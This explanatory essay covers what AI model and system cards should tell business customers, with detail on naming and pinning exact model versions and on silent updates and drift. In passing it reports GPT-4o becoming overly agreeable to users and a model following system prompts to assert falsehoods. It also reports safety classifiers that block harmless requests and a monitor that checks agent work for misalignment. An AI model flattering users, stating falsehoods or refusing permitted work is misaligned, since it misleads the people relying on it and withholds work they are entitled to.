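# What an AI model card should tell customers: intended use, out-of-scope uses, tested limitations and the exact model version

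## What a model card is and who relies on it

A model card is a document that describes an AI model, what it is for, how its maker tested it and where it fails. Researchers proposed the format in 2018 with small, single-purpose models such as image classifiers in mind. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI now publish such documents for their large language models, under the name "model card" or "system card". A customer here is a person or firm deciding whether to build on a model that someone else trained. The card is the maker's chance to explain, before the customer pays, what the model can and cannot do.

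A mid-sized retailer wants an assistant to answer shoppers' questions about orders and refunds, and its engineers have a shortlist of three models. They need to know which model they would get when their software sends a request, whether they would still get the same one in six months, and whether the maker offers it for this sort of work or mainly for writing code. They would like test results from conditions close to their own, such as short, badly typed questions, some of them in Polish, about a refund policy the model has never seen. They also need to know how the model goes wrong, because refusing the occasional harmless question is a smaller problem than inventing a refund policy, which costs the retailer money. The retailer should run its own tests, but it cannot test three models on everything, and only the maker knows some of what it needs, such as what changed since the last version.

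### Where the format came from

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model should come with a record one to two pages long. They posted the paper that year and published it in January 2019 at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in Atlanta. They were responding to a series of failures that had been discovered too late. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. Her later work with Timnit Gebru, one of the paper's authors, showed disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Buyers could hardly have learned this from the systems' documentation, which, where it existed, contained very little about performance, intended use or likely pitfalls.

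Other industries documented their products better. Makers of electronic components supply datasheets that record how a part performs under different test conditions, and Mitchell and colleagues wanted similar documents for models. They based the field for out-of-scope uses on the warning labels on food and toys. They also pointed to medicine and car safety, where averages had hidden harm to particular groups. For example, crash testers introduced dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in real side impacts.

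The template that came out of this has nine sections.

| Section | What the maker writes there |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model and when, which version it is and how it differs from earlier ones, the type of model, the licence, and where to send questions |
| Intended use | The tasks and users the makers had in mind, and the uses that are out of scope |
| Factors | Whatever might change performance (groups of people, the camera or microphone, the surroundings), and which of these the maker tested |
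| Metrics | The measures of performance, the reasons for choosing them, any decision threshold, and how the maker estimated uncertainty |
| Evaluation data | The test datasets, why the maker chose them, and how it prepared them |
| Training data | The same detail where possible; otherwise at least the mix of groups in the data |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor alone and for factors in combination, such as age and gender together |
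| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, uses that bear on health or safety, possible harms and who would suffer them, and steps taken to reduce them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Anything left over: groups missing from the test data, further tests worth running, advice on use |

One of the paper's two worked examples, a card for a smile detector built at Google and the University of Toronto, shows how much a short card can hold. It identifies the model as version 1, from 2018. It lists light uses such as drawing cartoon smiles on photographs, and rules out reading people's emotions because the annotators labelled smiles by appearance alone. It then gives error rates, with 95% confidence intervals, for slices of the test data (subsets scored separately) by age and gender. The false discovery rate, which here is the share of "smiling" verdicts that are wrong, is much higher for older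 men than for other groups. A firm making a photo app for retirement homes could reject the detector for that reason alone. The card also lists race and skin type as factors that the tests did not cover.

A smile detector has one task, so its intended use is easy to state. A large language model can draft contracts, write software and answer questions about refunds, and the list of factors that might affect its performance has no obvious end. Mitchell and colleagues accommodated such differences by letting makers adapt the sections to the model and its readers, but this also lets each maker decide how much to tell customers.

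### Seven kinds of reader

The customer was never the only audience. Mitchell and colleagues had seven kinds of reader in mind:

- machine learning practitioners, who want to know how well a model suits a given use and to follow its performance over time
- developers of other models, who compare results with their own
- software developers, who design products around the model's output
- policymakers, who need to understand how a system may fail people
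- organisations deciding whether to adopt the technology
- people with some knowledge of machine learning, who want to know their options for adapting or combining models
- people whom the model's output affects, who might use the card to understand a decision or to seek a remedy

The retailer appears in this list twice, since its managers decide whether to adopt the model and its engineers build on it. Its shoppers belong to the last group. All seven groups were supposed to get what they needed from a page or two, which seems too short even for a smile detector. A policymaker wants to know how a model might hurt people in general, while the retailer wants to know whether it will state the refund period correctly in Polish. A longer card can therefore help the policymaker without helping the retailer.

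### The model and the system around it

The provider is the organisation that makes the model available and writes the card. The retailer is the provider's customer, and the shoppers who type questions into the finished assistant are end users.

The model itself is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are fixed by training. Customers usually get a system, which is the model plus whatever the provider has added to it. One common component is a system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Another is a safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that scans requests or answers and blocks some of them. A third is a router, software that decides which of several models answers a request.

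Each of these can change what the retailer's shoppers see. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) says the company puts a fixed prefix in the system prompt of every customer who uses the model through its API (the interface through which one company's software calls another's) and filters incoming requests. Anthropic sells one set of weights as two products. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, says the two differ only in their safeguards. Fable is open to everyone and has stricter classifiers for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is available only to vetted users. The company expects Fable's classifiers to block some harmless requests too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the company kept this arrangement for the next version.

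Routing can be the most confusing of the three for a customer. Mowshowitz, in the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, noted that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions would send a Fable user to an older model, Opus 4.8. A laboratory supplier might therefore read Fable's card and pay for Fable, but get answers about enzymes from Opus 4.8.

For the same reason, a test result applies to the configuration that was tested. Anthropic found that on claude.ai, its chat site, safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. The retailer will write its own system prompt, so it cannot count on the same improvement. Anthropic does at least state for each test whether it examined Fable or Mythos.

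Models also change over time. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, whose weights do not change. Anthropic uses the word for the copies it takes at various points during training, and reports results from the final ones unless it specifies otherwise. The customer's software requests a model by sending a model identifier, a short string of text. Some identifiers always refer to the same snapshot, while others are aliases, which the provider can move from one snapshot to another. If the retailer's engineers use an alias, the provider can change the model behind their assistant without the retailer doing anything, and the card the engineers read may no longer apply.

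### From two pages to two hundred

The developers of the most capable models, often called frontier laboratories, now put most of their effort into system cards rather than model cards. A system card reports capability and safety tests of a model and its safeguards, and is much longer than the model card proposed in 2018. Anthropic's September card ends on page 212, and Mowshowitz put the card for Fable 5, published in June, at 319 pages. Google DeepMind's equivalent, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), has entries past page 92 in its table of contents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a web document with no page count. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards and found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or roughly sixty pages at 500 words a page.

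The longest chapter in Anthropic's September card, at 49 pages, is about alignment, which here means whether the model behaves as its developers and users intend or deceives them, evades oversight and so on. Capabilities take up 40 pages, tests under the company's policy on catastrophic risks 31, and the model's own possible welfare 27. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, went through the November successor chapter by chapter, and that card covers topics in much the same order. No heading in the September contents list reads "intended use" or "limitations". A short paragraph on page 12 covers permitted uses and links to a separate usage policy.

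Plenty in those 212 pages would still interest the retailer. On page 4, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions from memory less often than Mythos 5 did, so it gives more correct answers but also more wrong ones. Giving a wrong answer instead of declining is close to what a support assistant must not do. Anthropic also reports on that page that the model is more likely than recent Claude models to follow a system prompt that asks it to assert falsehoods, if it judges them to be low in harm. Results on harmless requests start on page 61, and results by language are on pages 199 and 200. An engineer could put together a decent customer's card from this material in a couple of days, but the provider is far better placed to do that work.

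The two documents differ because they serve different decisions. A system card is mainly evidence about whether the laboratory was right to release the model with the safeguards it chose. Researchers and regulators need that evidence in full, and a two-page summary of whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon would not satisfy them. But the answer does little to help a retailer choose among three models for refund questions. To decide whether to use a model for that job, the retailer needs a short document with the relevant facts in predictable places. I would not substitute either document for the other.

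Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index page lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon, last updated on October 13, 2026, that is separate from the safety report. The company's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) says such cards should give developers "essential, summarized information". Its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) also distinguishes cards from technical reports, which it likens to academic papers. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), the company hoped that fuller information on intended uses and other topics would help developers build better applications.

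A short card can still give the customer little information. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* describes intended use in one sentence, naming agentic workflows, coding tasks and "multi-week enterprise processes". The retailer has to guess whether a support assistant counts as an agentic workflow. For known limitations, the company refers readers to the card for a different model, Gemini 3 Flash.

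Providers also revise both kinds of document after publication, so the date on a copy matters. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and by September 9 had expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests. The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 records a substantive correction for customers choosing between the two. Two days after release, the company corrected figures in three sections where "Mythos" appeared instead of "Fable".

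Whatever its length or title, a document is useful to the retailer to the extent that it answers four questions:

- Which model is this, down to the exact version that will answer the shoppers?
- What is it for, and under what conditions does the provider offer it?
- What is it not for?
- How does it fail, how often, and in which tests did the provider find out?

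## Naming the exact model: aliases, snapshots and hashes

The second worked example from Mitchell and colleagues is a card for a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity, meaning rudeness likely to make people leave a discussion. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built it in 2017 and offered it to other websites through Perspective API. The card gives separate results for version 1, the original, and version 5, the latest at the time. The test sentences came from templates, so the same sentence appears many times with only the identity term changed. For each term, the card reports how well the classifier separated toxic sentences from harmless ones. Version 1 did badly on several terms, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", as some of its users had already found. After Jigsaw's team worked on this bias, version 5 gave much more even results.

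Versions 1 and 5 had the same product name. Suppose a forum for gay teenagers had read the version 5 results while its software was still calling version 1. The results would have accurately described a model the forum wasn't using, and the scores it received would have puzzled its moderators. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that a card needs an update with every release. The customer also needs a way to check that the model answering its requests is the one described on the card.

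The rest of the card depends on that check. Each test result describes one snapshot, and the stated limitations summarize such results. The provider also relies partly on them to decide which uses to offer the model for. If the weights change, the old results may still hold, but nobody knows until someone repeats the tests.

### From the name in the request to the model that answers

Suppose the retailer's assistant sends a shopper's question with `gpt-4o` as the model identifier. The provider's software looks up the identifier and, if it is an alias, replaces it with the identifier of the snapshot it currently points to. The question then goes to servers that run that snapshot with whatever system prompt, classifiers and settings the provider applies. Some interfaces return the snapshot's name along with the answer.

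*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), a replication of an earlier study of the models' moral judgements, recorded that requests for `gpt-4o` came back labelled `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, and requests for `o3` came back as `o3-2025-04-16`. The alias `gpt-4o` did not point to the newest snapshot, since `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` already existed.

The retailer can keep the same record with little effort by logging the returned name with every answer. If complaints about refunds start on a Tuesday, the retailer can check the log to see whether the snapshot changed that day. Provider documentation is a poor substitute for the log, since only two of the nine providers in the survey *Silent Updates* (2026) publish a central list of which alias points to which snapshot.

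### What each kind of name guarantees

Customers meet at least six kinds of name, and some of them look alike.

| Kind of name | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Family name | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nothing in particular; it may cover several snapshots |
| Moving alias | `gemini-flash-latest` | The provider's rule for choosing the snapshot, at best |
| Dated identifier | `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23` | The snapshot, until the provider retires it |
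| Fixed identifier without a date | `claude-sonnet-4-6` | The snapshot, until the provider retires it |
| Repository commit | A commit ID on Hugging Face | Every file in the repository as it stood at one moment |
| Content hash | A version ID on Replicate | The exact contents from which the hash was computed |

A model's family name is too imprecise for documentation. Anthropic used "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" for a snapshot from June 2024 and again for an upgraded one from that October, so a model card that gives only that name could describe either. On Amazon's and Google's clouds, the October model had "v2" in its identifier, while in Anthropic's own API the two identifiers differed only by date.

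The date in a model identifier makes it easy to see that the name refers to one version, but the customer still relies on the provider's promise not to change the weights behind that name. A provider can make the same promise about an undated name, but the customer then has to read the documentation to learn of it.

Customers can identify the exact version more reliably when anyone can download the model. Developers publish many such models on Hugging Face, which stores each one in a repository, a folder with a full history of changes. Software that requests the repository by name alone normally gets the current files, so the name works as a moving alias. If the request includes a commit ID, which identifies one point in that history, the software gets the same files every time.

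A content hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing a single byte of the file changes the hash, so the hash identifies the file's exact contents. Replicate, a model-hosting company, identifies model versions by 64-character strings of this sort, and customers can put one in a request. Someone who has the file can compute the hash again and compare it with the one on the card. A customer of a hosted service doesn't have the file, so they have to trust that the host is running the version the hash identifies.

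Even a hash identifies only the data it was computed from. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a paper on common mistakes in security research with language models, recommends that researchers specify the exact snapshot by its endpoint version, commit ID or access date. For open models, it also recommends specifying the quantization level, meaning how coarsely the host has rounded the weights to save memory. Rounding can change the answers, so the retailer's shoppers may get different replies from two hosts that offer the same open model under the same name.

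### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* gives the company's current naming rules. Models from before the 4.6 generation have a date in their identifier, as in `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`. On Anthropic's own interface, they also have a shorter alias, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5`, which points to the most recent dated snapshot of that version. From the 4.6 generation on, identifiers have no date. The short name `claude-sonnet-4-6` identifies one fixed snapshot, and any updated model gets a new identifier.

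Anthropic can point `claude-sonnet-4-5` to a different snapshot, but `claude-sonnet-4-6` is fixed, though nothing in the names shows the difference. Anthropic calls the belief that the newer names can also change snapshots "a common misconception". *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) pinned its OpenAI models to dated snapshots, found no dated identifier for Claude Opus 4.7, and warned that the model was therefore open to "silent model drift". *Silent Updates* makes the same mistake, giving `claude-sonnet-4-6` as an example of an alias. If researchers who study versioning can misread these names, the retailer's engineers probably will too. A sentence on the card saying whether the model name is fixed would prevent this.

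Anthropic had a different arrangement in 2025, when it offered aliases ending in `-latest` and typically moved them to a new snapshot within a week of the snapshot's release. It recommended these aliases for experiments and dated names for production.

Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier, but it can still change the router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the software that picks each piece of text from the options the model has scored). These changes occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. Anthropic tells customers that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause if a stable identifier starts to behave differently. The effect could be more than minor for the laboratory supplier whose enzyme questions go to an older model. The supplier can pin Fable's weights, but a change to the biology classifier could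 still alter how many of its questions Fable answers.

Researchers who need unchanging models have run into the same limit. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of whether people now judge model answers more strictly, relied on 33 dated snapshots and 73 downloadable models and excluded aliases from its fixed comparisons. A provider could still have served a fixed version with a new system prompt, a different sampling setting or a tighter limit on answer length. The study used answer length as a check because most such changes would affect how much a model writes. The retailer could log answer length for the same reason, though this would not catch a change that left the length the same, such as a wrong refund period in an otherwise identical sentence.

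### OpenAI's and Google's rules

OpenAI's *API Overview* tells customers to expect behaviour to change between snapshots and recommends that they pin versions and run their own tests. OpenAI's guide to generating text "strongly" recommends pinning production applications to a snapshot, such as `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23`. The guide's code samples use `gpt-6.2-astra`, whose name has no date.

An engineer can't be sure of following this advice with a GPT-6 model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page says snapshots let customers "lock in a specific version of the model", but it lists `gpt-6-astra` as both the alias and the only snapshot. The name is probably fixed, like those Anthropic uses, but the page doesn't state, as Anthropic does, that the name will never point to a different version. `gpt-4o` was also an undated name, and it had dated snapshots behind it. Since the engineer can't request anything more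 exact, the best course is to use `gpt-6-astra`, log what the API returns and watch for a dated version.

OpenAI deliberately changes which model some of its other names refer to. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists updates to the model behind `chat-latest` on June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026. The rule for choosing the model also changed. In June the name referred to the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT, but by August it referred to the latest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers. OpenAI recommends other models for production use. Confusingly, it calls `chat-latest` a "snapshot" and also says it will regularly update the underlying snapshot.

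An alias can also determine which model in a family a customer gets. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna, and a request for `gpt-5.6` goes to Sol, the most capable. A customer who tested Luna and then requested `gpt-5.6` would get a different model at a different price.

Google sorts the names on its Gemini API into four groups:

- Stable names, such as `gemini-3.5-flash`, point to a specific model that "usually" does not change. Google recommends these for most production applications.
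- Preview names, such as `gemini-2.5-flash-preview-09-2025`, point to models that customers may use in production but that Google can withdraw with two weeks' notice.
- Latest names, such as `gemini-flash-latest`, move with every new release of that variant. Google emails customers two weeks before it changes the model.
- Experimental names point to models that Google considers generally unsuitable for production.

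"Usually" gives customers little assurance, and Google's list doesn't describe the exceptions. Customers also can't learn much from a date in a model's name, since in Google's examples the preview name has one and the stable name does not.

The meaning of "latest" depends on where the customer buys the model. On the Gemini API, a "latest" alias can point to a stable, preview or experimental release. On Google's cloud platform for businesses, the auto-updated alias always points to the latest stable model, according to Google Cloud's *model versions* page. Two teams at the retailer could therefore request Google's latest model at the same time and get different ones.

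Two weeks' notice gives the retailer enough time to run tests it already has, but not to write them from scratch. A small firm may not see the email until after the change.

### A missing pin as a defect in code

A "code smell" is a pattern that makes software worse without being an outright bug. Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025), in *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, proposed five for software that uses language models. One is requesting a model without pinning its version. They wrote a program to detect these patterns and ran it on 200 open-source projects, where it found missing pins in 72 (36%). Those 72 projects produced 2,472 alerts, about 34 each, which suggests that teams that use an alias once copy it throughout their code. The researchers checked a sample of 23 of these alerts by hand and found that 22 were correct.

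A later, larger study, *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026), searched 692 projects containing 171,194 files for nine patterns. Missing pins were by far the most common, appearing in 381 projects (55%) and accounting for 15,100 of the 28,617 alerts. This time seven people labelled a sample of files without seeing the program's output. Measured against their labels, 87% of the program's alerts for missing pins were correct, and the program found 86% of the cases they had identified.

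The rise from 36% to 55% is weak evidence that the habit is spreading, because the team changed its method between the two measurements. It extended its program and reduced the number of stars (marks of approval from other programmers) a project needed to be included, from more than 20 to at least three. Developers of less popular projects may well be less careful. All the projects were open source, so the figures do not apply directly to a retailer's private code.

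The count may be too high because the program reads one file at a time and can miss a pin set elsewhere in the project. It also flags aliases and "non-versioned" family names, and some of these alerts may be wrong because a name like `claude-sonnet-4-6` looks unversioned but is fixed. Even if a large share of the alerts were wrong, the owners of a lot of software would still be unable to tell from their own code which model card applies to it.

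The problem is easy to fix. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues recommend sending all requests through one central piece of code that accepts only pinned identifiers, with an automatic check that rejects aliases before new code goes live. They found the problem in about 3% of the files they searched, so most teams would have few places to change.

### What the identity field should hold

The date and version entries in the 2018 template are probably enough for a smile detector. A customer who uses a model through a provider's interface needs more detail, because the provider decides which model the name refers to and when the name stops working.

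GPT-6 Astra is a fair test of how much of this information a customer can already find. The table shows the field filled in from OpenAI's developer pages and AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* page for Amazon Bedrock, the cloud service through which AWS sells access to other companies' models.

| Line | What the provider should state | What the pages give for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The exact string to request, and whether it is fixed or an alias | `gpt-6-astra`, listed as both |
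| Release date | The day this snapshot became available | September 3, 2026 |
| Weights | Whether they stay the same for the life of the identifier; for downloadable models, the commit, hash and quantization level | A general statement that snapshots lock in a version |
| Surrounding components | Which parts of the system the pin covers, and which the provider may change | A monitor checks some agent work for misalignment and can stop a conversation |
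| Names on other hosts | The matching identifier on each cloud service, and whether the model there is identical | `openai.gpt-6-astra` on Amazon Bedrock, with a `us.` or `global.` prefix for some kinds of access |
| Retirement date | The date, or the minimum notice if there is no date yet, and the suggested replacement | At least six months' notice for generally available models |

The customer has to gather this from several pages, and the most important entry is still ambiguous. A provider could clarify that entry by writing, "The weights behind this identifier will not change, but the safety classifiers and the router may, and we will list each change here with its date."

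The line on surrounding components is the one providers are most likely to leave out, because each company defines "the model" differently. It should cover anything that can change the model's answers without changing its name, including the system prompt, if the provider adds one, and the software that prepares images for the model. OpenAI corrected that software for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September and kept their existing identifiers.

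The same model can have different names on different platforms, which makes it harder to match a card to an invoice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` on Anthropic's interface, `anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929-v1:0` on Amazon Bedrock and `claude-sonnet-4-5@20250929` on Google Cloud. Some parts of a name are unrelated to the version. For example, the `global.` in `global.anthropic.claude-fable-5-2` relates to where Amazon processes the request. In 2025 Anthropic told customers that models with the same snapshot date were identical on every platform, and a card should include that statement for the model it describes.

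The retirement terms in a model card can decide whether a customer buys the model. On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. It may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. A retailer that needs a month to test a replacement should rule out preview models before comparing other options.

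### The case against pinning

Pinning has drawbacks, including missed improvements. A forum that had pinned version 1 of the toxicity classifier would have gone on misjudging comments about gay people after Jigsaw had a better version ready. An alias would have delivered the improvement without any work by the forum, which is a serious advantage for a small firm with no engineer to spare.

Pinning a snapshot also only postpones the move to a new model. On June 11, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down `gpt-5-2025-08-07` on December 11, sixteen months after the date in its name, and suggested GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement. A customer who had stayed on the old snapshot has to adapt to every difference between the two models at once. Instructions tuned for GPT-5 may work less well on the new model. With an alias that followed each release, the changes would have come in smaller steps.

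Providers retire aliases too, which weakens the argument against using dated snapshots because they will be retired. OpenAI scheduled the aliases `o1`, `o3-mini` and `o4-mini` for shutdown on October 23, 2026, the same day as the snapshots behind them. Customers using the aliases had to migrate by the same deadline and had less control over which version they were running until then.

Customers who pin a snapshot can still get fixes by upgrading. A retailer's engineers, for example, can test a new snapshot on a few hundred old refund questions while the current one keeps serving shoppers. They can switch once the results are good enough, and switch back if complaints rise. With an alias, the new model may start answering shoppers before the engineers have tested it, and they can go back only if they know the old snapshot's name and the provider still offers it. Some safety fixes reach pinned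 customers without an upgrade, because providers can update classifiers without changing the model's weights.

The objection does apply to customers who pin a version and forget about it, and there are probably many of them. They would do better to check for a new card every few months and put the retirement date in a calendar. An alias is reasonable for trying out a model, or for drafts that an employee will read before sending them. An assistant that promises refunds to shoppers without anyone checking its answers should run on a pinned version.

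## When the served model no longer matches its card

Even if the retailer's engineers pin a snapshot, save a copy of its card and log the model name returned with each answer, they still depend on the provider to run the model that the card describes. They can't inspect the weights, and the log records only what the provider's software reports. This trust is probably justified most of the time, but in 2025 alone, Google redirected a dated name to a newer model, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within four days, and faults in Anthropic's servers degraded some answers for weeks.

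### What an outsider can check

In *Silent Updates*, published in August 2026, Sophia Abraham and Ben Bucknall measured how much of this a customer can check from public information. They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts that also serve other companies' models. They call an update silent if it materially changes a system's behavior and the provider doesn't both disclose it and tie it to a named version and date. A new safety classifier can therefore be a silent update even if the model's weights stay the same.

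Each of the nine providers could score up to 37 points on 29 questions about version names, change logs, retirement, safety tests and similar matters. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8, and the average was 16.4. The individual answers are more useful to a customer than the totals.

| What a customer might look for | Providers that have it, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
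| A change log or release notes | 8 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| Documentation of a name that customers can pin | 5 |
| Terms of service that allow outside benchmarking | 3 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way for outsiders to confirm that the served model is the tested one | 0 |

Most of these providers test their models and publish the results, but they don't connect the results to a model name customers can request. GPT-5 is the study's main example. OpenAI published a forty-page system card with safety scores for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. The API offers a snapshot called `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, but the card doesn't specify which scores, if any, apply to it.

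Anthropic is the partial exception. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 says the company ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, and the model's name permanently refers to that snapshot. But some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. That is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but those figures don't describe the model a customer gets.

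`claude-sonnet-4-6` is misread as an alias in the study, but this doesn't affect Anthropic's score here. Abraham and Bucknall treated the company's newer model names as fixed when they scored its safety reports, as Anthropic's documentation does.

The zero in the last row reflects a demanding standard. Even if an API returns exactly the name printed in the safety report, the customer has only the provider's word that the weights, system prompt and classifiers match. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes how a provider could prove it by running the model inside a protected area of the hardware, which records the weights and settings at startup and signs every answer with a key tied to that record. Any later change would produce a different record. Commercial services would need new hardware support and a system for managing the keys,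 so the retailer is unlikely to get this soon, and a refund assistant hardly needs it. The retailer would gain more from a card that names the tested snapshot, which the provider could do by adding one line of text.

One author assigned all the scores. The other checked whether the evidence supported them but did not rescore the providers, so we don't know how closely two raters would agree. A zero means that the pair found no public evidence of a practice, which the provider may still follow internally. The number of providers that document changes in the behaviour of existing models is four in the text but three in the score beside it. I doubt that these weaknesses affect the main result, because the pair searched specifically for counterexamples to each zero.

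The low figure for benchmarking depends partly on how the study interpreted providers' terms. Cohere's terms explicitly forbid benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against building competing products, which the study counted because they could plausibly cover benchmarking. These clauses are probably not aimed at a retailer that privately tests its own refund assistant, but they could discourage the independent testers whose published results the retailer would like to read.

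### The same name on different dates and hosts

DeepSeek has offered a model called `deepseek-chat` since May 2024. According to *Silent Updates*, the model behind that name went through ten documented releases in nineteen months, so a card for any one release would have been out of date after about two months on average. Customers could follow the changes in DeepSeek's release notes, but not from the model name, which stayed the same.

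The same model can also behave differently depending on who hosts it. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, and OpenAI's own API does not have that filter. Together AI states the number format in which it serves the open model `gpt-oss-120b`, while Groq serves the same weights but doesn't state the format it uses. Six of the seven hosts still scored three out of four on the study's transparency questions, so the scores won't help the retailer choose between them. If the retailer buys an OpenAI model through Azure, it should read Azure's page on filtering as well as OpenAI's card.

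None of the seven providers that run both a chatbot and an API discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses. So a manager at the retailer who tries out refund questions in a chatbot may be testing a different model from the one the engineers plan to buy.

### Three cases from 2025

*Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (Kilpatrick, 2025) announced an updated version of Google's model on May 6, 2025. Requests for the previous version, dated 03-25, would now go to the new one, dated 05-06, so "no action is required". Google updated the model card at the same time.

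Some developers found that they did need to act. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one reported that requests had gone from taking 20 seconds to more than five minutes. Another posted an API response showing that a request for the March model had come back labelled 05-06. A third tester compared outputs at fixed settings and found that the March name still led to the March model on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for businesses, so for a while the same dated name led to different models on two Google services.

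Other developers replied that Google had never promised to keep preview models stable, and the complainants conceded that its documentation allowed changes without notice. Google also named both versions on the day, so the redirect wasn't silent by the definition in *Silent Updates*. But customers had no time to prepare, and a date in a model's name is of little use if the provider can redirect that name to another version. One developer would have preferred the old name to stop working, since an error is easier to diagnose than a model that behaves oddly. Google later redirected the 05-06 name as well, according to a reply in another forum thread, *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*.

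In late April 2025, shortly before Google's case, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI traced this to a training update that gave too much weight to short-term signs of user approval, and it reversed the update within four days. As Ristea and Mavroudis point out, the model was labelled GPT-4o throughout. Researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied.

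Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs in the software and hardware that served its models. On August 5, 2025, the first bug sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A change on August 29 in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made this worse, and InfoQ (2025) reported that the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31. A second bug corrupted some answers from three models, and a third affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

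A customer who logged the returned model names would have noticed Google's redirect at once. The log would probably not have helped with Anthropic's bugs, because customers were requesting the right models but the servers were running them badly. To detect that sort of change, a customer has to look at the answers.

### The 2023 study of GPT-4

People have argued about changing models since at least July 2023, when *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to show that GPT-4 was getting worse. The study compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the share of its programs that ran as delivered and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%. Both models are long out of date, but people still cite the study as evidence of silent updates.

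The study that found the fall in working code compared two dated snapshots, both available through OpenAI's API. It shows how much an update can change a model's behaviour, and so what might happen to a customer whose alias moves to a new snapshot. It doesn't show that the model behind a fixed name changed, although Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) write in *Test Before You Deploy* that the fall happened "without any version change".

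The headline figures also need care because the June version of GPT-4 tended to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. Once the researchers removed everything that wasn't code, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% of the March ones. The programming had improved, but any customer software that ran the output directly would have broken.

The first version of the study tested whether the models could identify primes using 500 numbers, all of them prime. In response, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested the models on 500 composite numbers in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Because the original test contained only primes, this change in guessing looked like a large loss of ability.

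Chen and colleagues' revised study includes 500 composite numbers and still finds a large gap between the March and June versions. The choice of composites probably explains why Narayanan and Kapoor's results differ. They left out composites with any factor below 30, which are the easy ones. The revised study picked composites at random, and most of those are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could identify many of them when it reasoned step by step. The June version did not follow the instruction to do so, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four.

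The critics' broader point was that capability differs from behaviour, because a model may still be able to do something that it no longer does in response to a particular prompt. Companies regularly adjust behaviour through fine-tuning, a relatively cheap round of extra training that can change behaviour a lot while leaving the underlying abilities much the same. I think the critics were right that the study didn't show a loss of ability. They also accepted that a change in behaviour can break a customer's product just as a loss of ability can. A retailer cares whether its existing instructions still produce correct refund answers, and it can find out by testing the model's behaviour.

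### Measuring drift

The simplest way to measure drift is to run a fixed set of test requests on two occasions and divide the number of outcomes that differ by the total number of requests. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) defines drift in essentially this way, as the probability that two versions of a system produce different outcomes for the same request.
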